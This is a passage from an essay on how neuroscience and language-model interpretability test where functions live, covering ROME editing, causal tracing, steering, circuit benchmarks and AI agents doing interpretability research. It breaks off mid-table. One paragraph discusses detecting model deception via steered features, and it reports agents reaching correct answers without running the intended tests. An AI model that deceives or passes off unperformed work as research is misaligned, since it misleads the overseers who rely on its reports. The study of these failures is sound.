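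Activity can also spread from cell to cell. Newsome and colleagues tested for this by stimulating a part of MT that represents a part of the visual field away from the dots. The effect shrank greatly or vanished, which suggests little spread within MT. The current may still have worked through other areas that receive signals from MT, and some spread of this kind is necessary for the monkey to act on the signal. The researchers concluded that the monkeys' judgments depend partly on MT, not that all perception of motion does. They had deliberately chosen a display that suited MT neurons and gave other cells little useful input.

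### A distorted face

Hu and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Parvizi and colleagues among the evidence that face-selective parts of the brain help cause the perception of faces. The experiment involved a 45-year-old man with epilepsy who had electrodes on the surface of his brain. Scans and electrical recordings both showed two face-selective patches, about a centimetre apart, on the underside of his right temporal lobe. An electrode lay over each patch.

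The researchers passed a current of a few milliamperes between the two electrodes for about a second while the man looked at someone in the room. "You just turned into somebody else," he told the examiner. "Your face metamorphosed." He later explained that the face had lost its shape rather than become another person's. He described such distortions in seven trials with current between these electrodes, but in none of the four sham trials without current or the three trials at a nearby pair of electrodes that were not face-selective. When he looked at a television and at writing on a balloon, once each, he noticed only slight changes that he could not describe. The current did not clearly impair his ability to name famous people from photographs. He got one of five wrong with the current on and two of five wrong with it off.

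Stimulation showed that activity in this region affects how a face looks, which recording could not have shown. The evidence that the effect is specific to faces is weaker, because it comes from one patient and two trials with objects. The current was also about 300 times as strong as in the monkey experiment, and each electrode covered roughly 500,000 neurons.

Later results were mixed. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* reports stimulating 52 sites in the same general area, 24 of them face-selective. Patients reported distorted faces only when the current was on, and only at some of the face-selective sites. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal because they had too little time at the bedside for proper controls. Cicmil and Krug describe another study in which stimulation over the fusiform face area produced nothing or a simple spot of light.

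In *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* (2024), Angelini, Jacques and colleagues measured how far the effects of electrical stimulation spread in a 34-year-old man with electrodes deep in both hemispheres. He watched six pictures a second, and every fifth picture was a face, so activity that repeated 1.2 times a second was a response to the difference between faces and other objects. The researchers stimulated four face-selective sites in turn, for ten seconds at a time, and recorded from 61 face-selective contacts.

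Stimulating a single site significantly reduced the response to faces at 4 to 12 contacts in other regions, some in the opposite hemisphere. The general response to pictures hardly changed. If stimulation distorts how a face looks, the distortion might therefore arise far from the stimulated site. This patient noticed no change, however, perhaps because the faces appeared so briefly or because he was already poor at recognizing them.

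In this patient, stimulation reduced face-selective activity rather than increasing it. The same may have happened in Parvizi and colleagues' experiment, where the current distorted a real face but did not make the man see one that was absent. If so, the stimulation acted more like a brief lesion than like driving the cells, and the experiment is better evidence that normal face perception depends on the region than that activity there makes a person see a face. In Salzman and colleagues' experiment, the current did have the effect expected from increased activity in the stimulated cells.

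### Knowledge neurons

Researchers have also driven and edited parts of language models to find where the models store facts. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for the neurons BERT uses to fill in blanks such as "The capital of Ireland is __". They used 27,738 facts, each phrased in several ways.

They scored each neuron by raising its activation in small steps from zero to its natural value, a, and adding up the effect on the probability of the correct answer:

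score = a ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα = P(a) − P(0)

Here P(z) is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is z, P′ is the slope of P, and α runs from 0 to 1. The second equality follows from calculus. The score is therefore how much the probability of the correct answer falls when the neuron is set to zero, apart from the error from approximating the integral with 20 steps.

Dai and colleagues kept neurons that scored highly on most phrasings of a fact and called them knowledge neurons. They selected an average of 4.13 per fact from BERT's 36,864 neurons. They had adjusted the selection threshold until the average fell between two and five, so the small number is not itself a discovery.

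Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen by how active they were changed the probability by only about 1%. A fall of 29% takes a probability of 60% to about 43%, so zeroing the knowledge neurons did not usually erase the fact. Part of the fall also follows from the method, which selects neurons because zeroing them lowers the probability.

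In a more independent test, the neurons' activation averaged 0.485 on new web passages that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and 0.019 on passages chosen only because they mentioned the first part. But two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, while facts of different types shared almost none. Some of these neurons may therefore represent the relation "capital of" rather than Dublin.

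### Causal tracing and the ROME edit

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts in whole layers instead of single neurons. Their method, causal tracing, runs a model such as GPT-2 XL three times on a sentence like "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researcher saves all its internal activity.
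2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, the researcher adds the same noise but resets the residual stream to its clean value at one token and one layer.

If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored activity carries enough information about the Space Needle for the later layers to use.

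Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the stream at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the output of feed-forward layers on that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

The stream at layer 15 includes everything earlier layers wrote, so a successful restoration there does not show that layer 15 stores the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore repeated the tracing while holding the feed-forward layers' output on that token at its corrupted values. Restoring the stream in the lowest layers no longer helped, so the feed-forward layers in between must do something necessary with the name. The researchers proposed that these middle layers look up facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of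 the sentence.

They tested this by rewriting a fact with an edit called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats one feed-forward layer as a memory in which the neurons' activations, k, are the key and the layer's output, W k, is the value. W contains the output weights of all the layer's neurons. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, the researcher needs the key k* that the name "Space Needle" produces and a new value v* that leads the model to answer "Paris". The edit is then

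Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − W k*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k*)

The matrix C describes how the neurons' activations usually vary together, estimated from Wikipedia text, and helps to limit the damage to other facts. The simplest case leaves C out. Suppose a layer has two neurons and writes two numbers, the first in favour of "Seattle" and the second in favour of "Paris". The new value for the Space Needle is (0, 5):

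| Subject | Activations | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Louvre | (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Another Seattle landmark | (0.5, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 2.5) |

The edit doesn't affect the Louvre because the Louvre's key does not overlap with the Space Needle's. But the edit also moves the other Seattle landmark to Paris, so a good edit has to be specific as well as effective.

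On a standard test, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after editing with ROME, compared with 22.2% before. Ordinary training of a single layer reached 99.6%. ROME did better on a harder set of false statements, where its edits carried over to new phrasings without changing answers about other subjects, while rival methods failed at one or the other. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that middle feed-forward layers can store facts.

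But the formula makes any layer produce the value v* for the key k*, whatever that layer did before. The researcher finds v* by searching for a layer output that makes the model produce "Paris". The edit can therefore succeed wherever such an output exists, even if the layer never stored "Seattle". Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact. If so, a successful edit at one layer is weak evidence of which layer stored the old fact.

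### Whether tracing shows where to edit

If tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, editing should work best there. Hase and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) with GPT-J, a larger model. ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default because of tracing results averaged over many facts. Hase and colleagues compared how strongly tracing implicated a layer for a particular fact with how well an edit at that layer replaced the fact with a false one.

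Tracing gave no useful guidance about which layer to edit. The researchers could change facts by editing layers other than the ones where tracing located them. They also tried variants of the task, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing results were related to editing success in only one variant, and even there the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result.

The residual stream helps explain Hase and colleagues' result. Suppose layer 15 adds 4 to the score for "Seattle". If an edit at layer 6 adds 9 to the score for "Paris", and later layers don't change that contribution, "Paris" scores 5 higher. The old fact is still in layer 15, where tracing might correctly have found it. Tracing measures where information about the subject is enough to restore an answer, but an edit can work wherever a new contribution can override that answer. So the result doesn't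 refute tracing, but it means a successful edit is poor evidence for it.

Niu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, questioned whether these methods find facts. They used the methods to locate and edit grammatical patterns, such as the agreement between "this" or "these" and the noun that follows. The results were similar to those for facts, so the methods do not pick out a special store of knowledge. Edits to facts also often failed to carry over to synonyms or to the same relation stated in reverse. They concluded that feed-forward weights hold complex patterns of word use, which they would not call knowledge.

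The grammatical results are the stronger part of this argument, although feed-forward layers could store both facts and grammar. The reversal test is weaker evidence because language models that learn a fact in one direction during ordinary training often cannot state it in reverse either. An edit that fails the test may therefore be no worse than the model's original facts.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether a successful edit shows where a model encodes a behaviour. Earlier researchers had used probes to find attention heads linked to truthful answers, and had made a model more truthful by changing those heads' activity. Wang and Veitch adapted a training method to find the best possible edit at any given set of heads, then applied it to randomly chosen heads. The resulting edits could work as well as retraining the entire model.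 They concluded that a successful edit, by itself, provides little or no evidence that the edited place encodes the behaviour.

A researcher can still learn from an edit by comparing it with equally well-optimized edits at other locations. If the edit at one location succeeds and those at a hundred random locations fail, the location matters in some way. Without such a comparison, a successful edit may show only that the researcher searched hard enough to find one that worked. Parvizi and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind when they stimulated nearby electrodes.

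### A patch through a dormant pathway

A researcher can copy activity from a real text instead of searching for a new value, as ROME does. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that copying can mislead when the researcher copies only the part of the activity that lies along one direction.

A toy model has three neurons, A, B and C, and an output equal to 2B + C. On French text the activations are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. On English text the activations and the output are all 0. Neuron A tracks French but does not affect the output. Neuron B has a strong connection to the output but is always zero, so its pathway is dormant. Normally, only C makes the output differ between French and English text.

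To patch one direction d, of length 1, the researcher replaces the English activations h with

h′ = h + [d · (h_French − h)] d

The direction halfway between A and B is d = (0.71, 0.71, 0). The difference between the French and English activations is (1, 0, 1), and d · (1, 0, 1) = 0.71. Patching along d therefore adds 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71, 0), or about (0.5, 0.5, 0).

| Patched from French into English | Activations | Output |
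|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| A alone | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B alone | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| C alone | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction between A and B | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 |

The last patch changes the output exactly as real French would, without changing C. It works because A differs between the two texts and the chosen direction turns part of that difference into activity in B. A researcher who saw only the output might conclude that the model represents French along this direction, although A has no effect on the output and B never carries any information about French.

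Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in real language models, both in choosing between two names and in recalling facts. They also connected it to rank-one edits like ROME. An edit can work through a pathway that the model does not normally use for the fact, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in places where tracing had not found them.

Wu and colleagues, some of whom had developed a method for finding such directions, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They credited the original paper with advancing the field but argued that its definition of an illusion is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. A test based on that definition could therefore reject a correct explanation. They also attributed the illusions in real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained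 and evaluated their directions.

Despite the reply, the three-neuron example proves that a patch can have the right effect for the wrong reason. But the example is unusual in that B is exactly zero on every text. When information is spread over many neurons, a correct direction may well include some that a given later component ignores, so finding such neurons is not enough to dismiss the explanation. Patching the parts of a direction separately, and checking whether the resulting activations ever occur on ordinary text, gives better evidence than the output alone.

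### Steering beyond the natural range

Steering means adding to an activation, or holding it at a chosen value, while the model writes. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) held a sparse autoencoder feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its highest natural activation, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature can cause the model to write about the bridge, but its effect at ordinary levels may be different.

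Suppose a neuron's activation stays between 0 and 3 on all ordinary text, and the neuron adds 0.2 times its activation to the score for French words. On some English text, English words lead by 5. The neuron adds at most 0.6 at its natural activations, which is too little to overcome that lead. If a researcher sets the activation to 30, the neuron adds 6 and the model switches to French. The experiment shows that the neuron can make the model switch to French, but when the model writes French on its own, most of the increase in the French score must come from other parts of the model.

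Large activations can also affect later neurons that the steered neuron doesn't affect on ordinary text. If the weights connect it to a later neuron that responds only when its activation exceeds 10, and ordinary text never pushes it that high, the connection normally has no effect. At 30, the later neuron responds strongly, and whatever it does becomes part of the steering effect.

The model's rescaling step causes another problem. If the residual stream is (3, 4), it becomes (0.6, 0.8) when rescaled to a length of 1. Adding 100 times the direction (1, 0) gives (103, 4), which becomes about (0.999, 0.039). Almost any other text would end up at nearly the same point, so the output would depend on the added direction and hardly at all on the text. Adding enough of any direction, even a random one, has this effect. Researchers who see a striking change under strong steering therefore need to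 compare it with the effect of random directions of the same size.

A more informative experiment varies the activation within the range it has on real text and measures how the output changes at each level. Salzman and colleagues expressed the effect of electrical current as an equivalent change in the moving dots. A researcher could similarly express a steering effect as a change in the text, for example by finding how many French words in a prompt shift the output by the same amount. If changes within the neuron's natural range have no noticeable effect, the neuron may still be a convenient way to control the output, but it is unlikely to be what normally determines the output language.

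### Exact interventions and ordinary use

In a language model, a researcher can change one neuron without changing the rest of its layer, then record the later effects or block some of them, as Meng and colleagues did with the feed-forward layers. When stimulating the brain, Salzman and colleagues could not list the cells their current had reached, and Angelini and colleagues could measure how far their current spread only where their patient had electrodes.

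With this precision, researchers know exactly what they changed, but not whether the model would ever make the same change itself. The Transmitter's *Trading places* points out that neuroscientists usually credit a function to the neurons whose stimulation or silencing changes behaviour, and treats the false localizations in artificial networks as a warning for brain research too. In the three-neuron example, the patch suggested the wrong pathway even though every number was known exactly.

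To find out what a part does in ordinary use, a researcher has to study it on texts where the behaviour occurs without intervention. If steering a feature can make a model deceive, the researcher can collect cases in which the model deceives without steering and check whether the feature is active in them. Holding the feature at its usual level for honest text would then test whether the deception depends on it, provided that other components do not compensate. If the feature is inactive in those cases, steering it could still make the model lie in an experiment, but an alarm based on it would miss the lies the model tells without steering.

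## Systems in which every part can be observed

Many errors in neuroscience are easy to excuse because researchers recorded too few cells, their lesions spread, or they could not follow the currents they applied through the tissue. If missing data were the main cause, these errors should disappear in a system where researchers can record and change every part.

### Olah's list of advantages

Chris Olah, who led the 2020 study of curve neurons, argued in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that his job is much easier than a neuroscientist's. His examples came from networks that classify images, generate images or play games, so each advantage he described needs checking for language models.

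His first point was that researchers can record the response of every neuron to as many inputs as they like, without noise or synaptic fatigue, and return later to the same neurons. This removes the half-hour limit that Quian Quiroga and colleagues faced, and the point applies fully to language models. A million tokens of text produce about 307 billion activations in GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, or roughly 600 gigabytes at two bytes each.

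Researchers also know every weight in an artificial network, whereas tracing the connections in a brain does not reveal whether each one excites or inhibits, or how strongly. A language model's weights are harder to interpret than an image network's. The weights of a curve neuron in an image network form a pattern that a person can recognize. A transformer neuron's input weights apply to the residual stream, whose individual numbers need not mean anything, so researchers must first work out what the directions in the stream represent.

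Image networks use the same weights at every position in a picture, so one curve detector covers the whole image. Olah compared the roughly 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex with about 1,000 distinct neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, few enough for a person to study them all. Transformers reuse their weights at every token, so a longer text adds no new neurons. But they still have hundreds of thousands of distinct neurons, which is why OpenAI had GPT-4 write the labels.

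Another advantage is that researchers can better separate the features that make a neuron fire from those that merely occur alongside them. A neuron that responds to photographs of dogs might detect a whole head, an ear or a parting in the fur. A program can start with an image of random noise and adjust it in small steps to make the neuron fire more. The features that emerge are there because they excited the neuron, apart from the effects of any constraints that keep the image looking natural. Neuroscientists have tried this using an artificial network as a model of the biological neuron, but the image may then contain features that excite only the model.

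This technique works less well for language because a word, unlike the brightness of a pixel, cannot be changed slightly. A program can make small changes to the vectors that represent words, but the resulting vectors may not match any real words. It can instead swap whole words, but this makes the search much clumsier.

Olah also listed the ability to intervene freely. Other researchers had removed trees and windows from generated images by ablating neurons, and had made a game-playing network unable to detect one kind of enemy while leaving its other skills intact. Interventions on language models are just as easy and exact.

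Researchers can all study the same artificial network. A neuroscientist who reports an interesting cell soon loses access to it, because the electrode comes out or the animal dies, and colleagues can never record from it. Olah and his collaborators all know unit 447 of one InceptionV1 layer as a car detector. Olah also noted that experiments on networks harm no animals, though he thought researchers should ask whether networks might at some point deserve moral consideration.

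Outside researchers can observe every part of a language model only if its developer releases the weights. Companies keep the weights of many of their most capable models secret, so outsiders can send text to these models and read the replies but cannot record or change their neurons. For example, nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the Golden Gate Bridge experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet. The four models in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, all have public weights, and the largest has eight billion parameters. Independent researchers therefore often have to assume that what they find in a small open model also holds for a larger closed one.

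Olah made a similar case to neuroscientists at a conference in 2026. According to an attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), he argued that language models are easier to study than brains, and that researchers who cannot understand the models probably cannot understand brains either. Two neuroscientists had already applied this reasoning to a much simpler machine.

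### A microprocessor running three video games

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip's circuit through a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall for ten seconds each and treated each game as a separate behaviour.

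Engineers already have a good explanation of how this chip works. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as a circuit that adds two stored numbers. That circuit is made of one-bit adders, each adder is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would lead towards this explanation.

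They first damaged each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on. They counted a game as lost to the damage if the chip never drew the game's first picture.

| Games lost | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | about 1,565 |

The usual logic of lesion studies would suggest that some of the 186 transistors might be Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording called this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations that are not specific to any game. Suppose that Donkey Kong's opening instructions include a subtraction and those of the other two games do not. Transistors used only for subtraction would then seem specific to Donkey Kong until someone tested a fourth game whose opening instructions also include one.

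The experiment included a control that many lesion studies lack, since it checked that damaging any one of the 186 transistors spared the two other games. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs and another that only Space Invaders needs would form a double dissociation. It would still be wrong to conclude that each transistor is specialized for its game, because each game combines many operations and three games are too few to separate them.

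Next, Jonas and Kording treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a nerve impulse and plotted the rate of these switches against the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. They displayed five of these and knew that none was directly related to the brightness of the pixel. The tuning probably arose because different stages of the game differ in both brightness and the operations they need.

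They also averaged the switching over patches of the chip, much as a brain scan averages over many cells. The averages had rhythms that differed between regions and resembled real brain signals, but in the chip these rhythms are by-products of the computation. Then they applied Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity improves predictions of another's activity beyond what the second region's own past allows. The test correctly linked the registers, which store numbers, to the accumulator, which holds results. But for Pitfall it missed the link in the other direction, and for Donkey Kong it wrongly indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

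Jonas and Kording also summarized the activity of all 3,510 transistors during Space Invaders as a mixture of six patterns. They compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew, and found that some patterns matched the chip's clock and one matched the signal for reading or writing memory. These signals are real and important, but knowing that the chip has a clock hardly explains how it adds two numbers. They had also chosen the number of patterns by hand, because six gave the most interpretable results.

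Most of these findings describe the data accurately, but they are misleading because they relate individual transistors or whole regions to games and pictures and leave out the adders and registers in between. Jonas and Kording thought that simpler tasks would help, such as making the chip repeat one arithmetic operation at every step. A better theory would also help, since researchers who already suspected that the chip contained adders could have searched for them.

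### Whether a chip is a fair test

Jonas and Kording acknowledged that brains differ greatly from chips. Neurons are noisy, work in parallel on a huge scale, and typically have thousands of times as many inputs as a transistor. A small team designed the chip over a few years, whereas brains evolved. In most animals, losing a single neuron matters little, but almost half of the chip's transistors were individually essential for all three games.

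A further objection is that a general-purpose chip can run any program, and the game is stored in memory outside it. No transistor could be for Donkey Kong, because engineers finished the chip years before anyone wrote the game. Training, by contrast, adjusts a language model's weights on the kinds of text that researchers later study, so a neuron for French is at least possible.

A prompt works partly like a program, so a language model differs less from a chip than it might seem. With the same weights, a model can translate a letter or check a tax form, depending on the prompt. A neuron that helps to compare two numbers might look like a tax neuron if researchers tested it only on tax forms and letters. Results from the chip do not settle whether functions are localized in brains or language models, but they are a clear case in which these methods were unreliable even with complete data.

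### Wiring diagrams of a worm and a fly

In 1986, biologists published a wiring diagram, or connectome, of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. A connectome of the adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, followed in 2024. A researcher can use such a diagram to trace the possible routes from a sensory cell to a muscle and choose which cells to test. Jonas and Kording mention that destroying a single interneuron in the worm can markedly change its behaviour.

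But the same wiring can do different things. Suppose that cells A and B both connect to cell C, which fires when its total input exceeds 1:

| Input from A when active | Input from B when active | C fires when |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | A or B is active |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | A and B are both active |
| 2 | −2 | A is active and B is not |

All three circuits have the same connections, so they look the same in a diagram that omits connection strengths. Neurons also release chemicals that spread beyond the synapses, so one cell can influence another even if the diagram shows no connection between them.

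The microprocessor had a complete connectome too. This allowed an exact simulation only because engineers already knew how a transistor turns its input into output. Jonas and Kording pointed out that nobody could yet measure how every neuron and synapse in a brain does the same. They also knew of no algorithm that could infer much about function from anatomy beyond sorting cells into types. One such algorithm sorted the chip's transistors into several types by their connections, although the chip physically has only one type.

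Researchers can read from a language model's weights which row of the table applies, and no chemicals act on the model outside its equations. They can therefore simulate it perfectly, as they can the chip, but they still have to find a description shorter than the simulation.

### Testing the tools on artificial networks

*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes using artificial networks to test which of neuroscience's methods work. The networks only have to satisfy the assumptions of the method. They don't have to solve a task the way the brain does, just as one method can apply to two species that use different strategies.

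Under her proposal, a researcher uses a method to form a hypothesis about how a network works, then tests the hypothesis with a new experiment on the same network. If the prediction fails, the method produced a plausible but incorrect explanation. Neuroscientists can rarely run the best experiment for such a test. They can also blame a failed explanation on an unrecorded brain region or a change in the animal's state, but researchers studying an artificial network cannot.

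Lindsay preferred trained networks to the microprocessor partly because their units, like neurons, add up weighted inputs and apply a nonlinear function, and because the networks process information in parallel. She also saw an advantage in researchers not knowing how the networks work. Researchers who know that a chip contains adders may steer an analysis towards adders and then credit the method with finding them. Artificial data with a tidy structure can also favour methods that find only tidy structures.

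Her test needs a demanding follow-up experiment, because a wrong hypothesis can pass an easy one. It therefore helps to have some networks for which the correct answer is known, although this may bias the researcher.

### Transformers that contain a known algorithm

*InterpBench* (2024) is a collection of 86 small transformers of this kind. For most of them, researchers write a short program in a language whose operations match those of a transformer. A compiler turns the program into weights, but these don't resemble the weights that training produces. The researchers therefore train a second transformer to carry out the same steps in corresponding components, and penalize it if any other component affects the answer.

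One program calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". Given "c, x, a", it should output 0, 1/2 and 1/3. A feed-forward layer marks each "x" as 1 and every other letter as 0, which gives 0, 1, 0. An attention head then averages the marks up to and including each position. A method for recovering circuits should identify these two components and the connections they use.

Researchers often score such methods by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one. Perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) tested eight methods, including variants, on 16 networks with known circuits. Several had median scores of about 0.95, including a new method that learns from networks with known circuits and then predicts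 the circuits of others.

A method can score 0.95 and still pick out many false connections, because true connections are rare. Suppose a network has 262 possible connections and 15 of them belong to the circuit. With a score of 0.95, an average true connection ranks below 5% of the 247 false ones, or about 12, so the 15 highest-ranked connections could include many false ones. When the researchers limited each method to at most as many connections as the true circuit has, the best median share of true connections recovered was about 59%, and the new method's was 46%.

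Some methods were better at preserving a network's behaviour than at finding the circuit its makers had built into it. Both are reasonable goals, but a researcher who sees only that the behaviour is preserved might wrongly assume that the method has found the original circuit.

Exact measurement does not guarantee success either. In *MIB*, researchers took one network whose circuit was known, patched every connection and measured each effect exactly. The resulting ranking scored 0.28, while a random ranking scored 0.44 and the best approximate method scored 0.81. The researchers used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, and this may partly explain the low score. Exact patching also tests each connection separately, as several of the approximate methods do, so it can miss connections that can substitute for each other.

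*InterpBench* describes testing methods on its simple networks as a "worst-case analysis", meaning that a method that fails on them will not work on the most advanced language models. Success is less informative, because each of these networks performs one small algorithm, while a language model combines many.

### AI agents as interpretability researchers

After researchers locate a circuit, they still have to explain what its parts do. They have begun to give this work to AI agents, which are language models that write code, run experiments and choose what to do next.

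In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six circuits that people had already explained. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each analysis of a component, and often arrived at the published explanation. But the same model did about as well when it received a fixed set of results and could not run experiments.

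Claude may have partly known the answers already. One circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When the researchers asked Claude about this circuit without giving it any data, it listed individual attention heads and their roles. They then mixed scrambled results into the data, and Claude's performance hardly fell until these made up more than about 70% of the data. Either Claude was relying on memory or it could still detect the pattern despite them.

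The published answers were not always reliable either. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token before the current one. Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time.

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 of the *InterpBench* circuits to reduce the risk of memorization. Their agent observes a component, proposes a role for it, and tests the proposal with an intervention, up to three times. With the best of four language models, the agent chose the correct role category out of five for 79% of components. Always choosing the most common category would have scored 44%. The best result for identifying a network's overall task was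 83%.

The agents were weakest at testing. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. When the researchers gave Claude Code, a general coding agent, 31 of the circuits without prescribing a method, it made a causal intervention in only 15. In 12 it relied on observation, and in the remaining four it inferred the task from examples without loading the network. It still identified as many tasks correctly as the structured agent using the same language model, so a correct answer is poor evidence that an agent did the research.

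Skipping or misreading such tests can lead to wrong descriptions of components in a real language model. Khan and colleagues also tried their agent on ten components of Llama-3-8B that earlier research had linked to adding three numbers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent described eight correctly and two partly correctly. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had best identified tasks in the small networks, it got seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause.

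Agents have a similar weakness when they search for features. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on finding the best feature for each of 20 concepts among the 131,072 features of a sparse autoencoder. For the concept "Portuguese", for example, the feature should respond to Portuguese text but not to English text about Portuguese. The best agent scored 92.91 out of 100 for selectivity, close to the 98.92 of features chosen by experts. But the best agent score for steering, which measures how much a feature makes the model write about the concept, was 31.47, compared with 57.75 for the experts' features. The comparison probably favours the experts, because some of their features came from public collections of features already known to steer well. The agents also often misread their own measurements.

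### A system that proposes its own hypotheses

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) went further in *Mechanist*, having agents propose hypotheses, test them with a library of 32 methods, and check the results. In one case, the agents studied how models distinguish facts from other people's beliefs. A model told that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles should still answer "New Jersey" when asked where the final is, and "Los Angeles" when asked where James believes it is.

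Pythia-1B was the main example because its developers had released copies saved throughout training. Setting one attention head to zero reduced accuracy on questions about beliefs from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on questions about facts was still 71%. Setting three other heads to zero reduced accuracy on facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on beliefs to 100%. The model's predictions on ordinary text hardly changed in either case.

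This looks like a double dissociation between facts and beliefs, but the second result may have a simpler explanation. A model that always repeats the city in the prompt would get every question about beliefs right and every question about facts wrong, so the three heads might suppress copying in general. Prompts that mention a city nobody believes to be the location, for example in an advertisement, would help distinguish the two explanations.

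### What cheap experiments have changed

Agents have made it much easier to check published work. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built agents that examine an interpretability study's code and data as well as its text. The agents agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. Haklay and colleagues could recheck the previous-token head because it is exactly as it was when others described it, whereas nobody can go back to the cell that fired for Jennifer Aniston.

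It is less clear that access to a model's internals helps an agent more than reading the model's replies does. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) reports no clear gain from current tools such as activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's activations.

Even with very fast experiments, researchers can exhaustively test only single parts or small combinations. At 1,000 tests a second, ablating each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons once would take about five minutes. Testing every pair would take a year and a half, and every group of three about 150,000 years. A researcher who already suspects a particular group could test it in a thousandth of a second.

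## Why full observation need not single out one explanation

A researcher who could run every possible experiment on a network might still not know how to describe what it does. The experiments would give every value in the network under every condition. A claim such as "these neurons check whether the two names match" is a higher-level description, and several such descriptions can fit the same values.

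Statisticians call a set of candidate explanations identifiable if the available data fit only one of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the formal condition. If θ and θ′ are two candidates, and P_θ is the distribution of data that θ predicts, then

θ ≠ θ′ implies P_θ ≠ P_θ′

Data can single out one explanation only if different explanations predict different data. If two candidates predict the same data, more data of the same kind will not help to choose between them. This problem differs from imprecise measurement, which improves as data accumulate.

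### One network, two descriptions

A hypothetical network computes exclusive-or, answering "yes" when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is on. One could describe its procedure as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". These procedures give the same answers but involve different steps.

The network has three neurons. Neuron 1 copies A and neuron 2 copies B. Neuron 3 adds A and B, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero. The output unit calculates n₁ + n₂ − 2n₃ and returns "yes" if the total exceeds 0.5.

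| Inputs that are on | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each description needs a mapping that shows where its steps are in the network:

| Description | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, but not both | "A or B" = n₁ + n₂ − n₃ | "Both" = n₃ | First − second |
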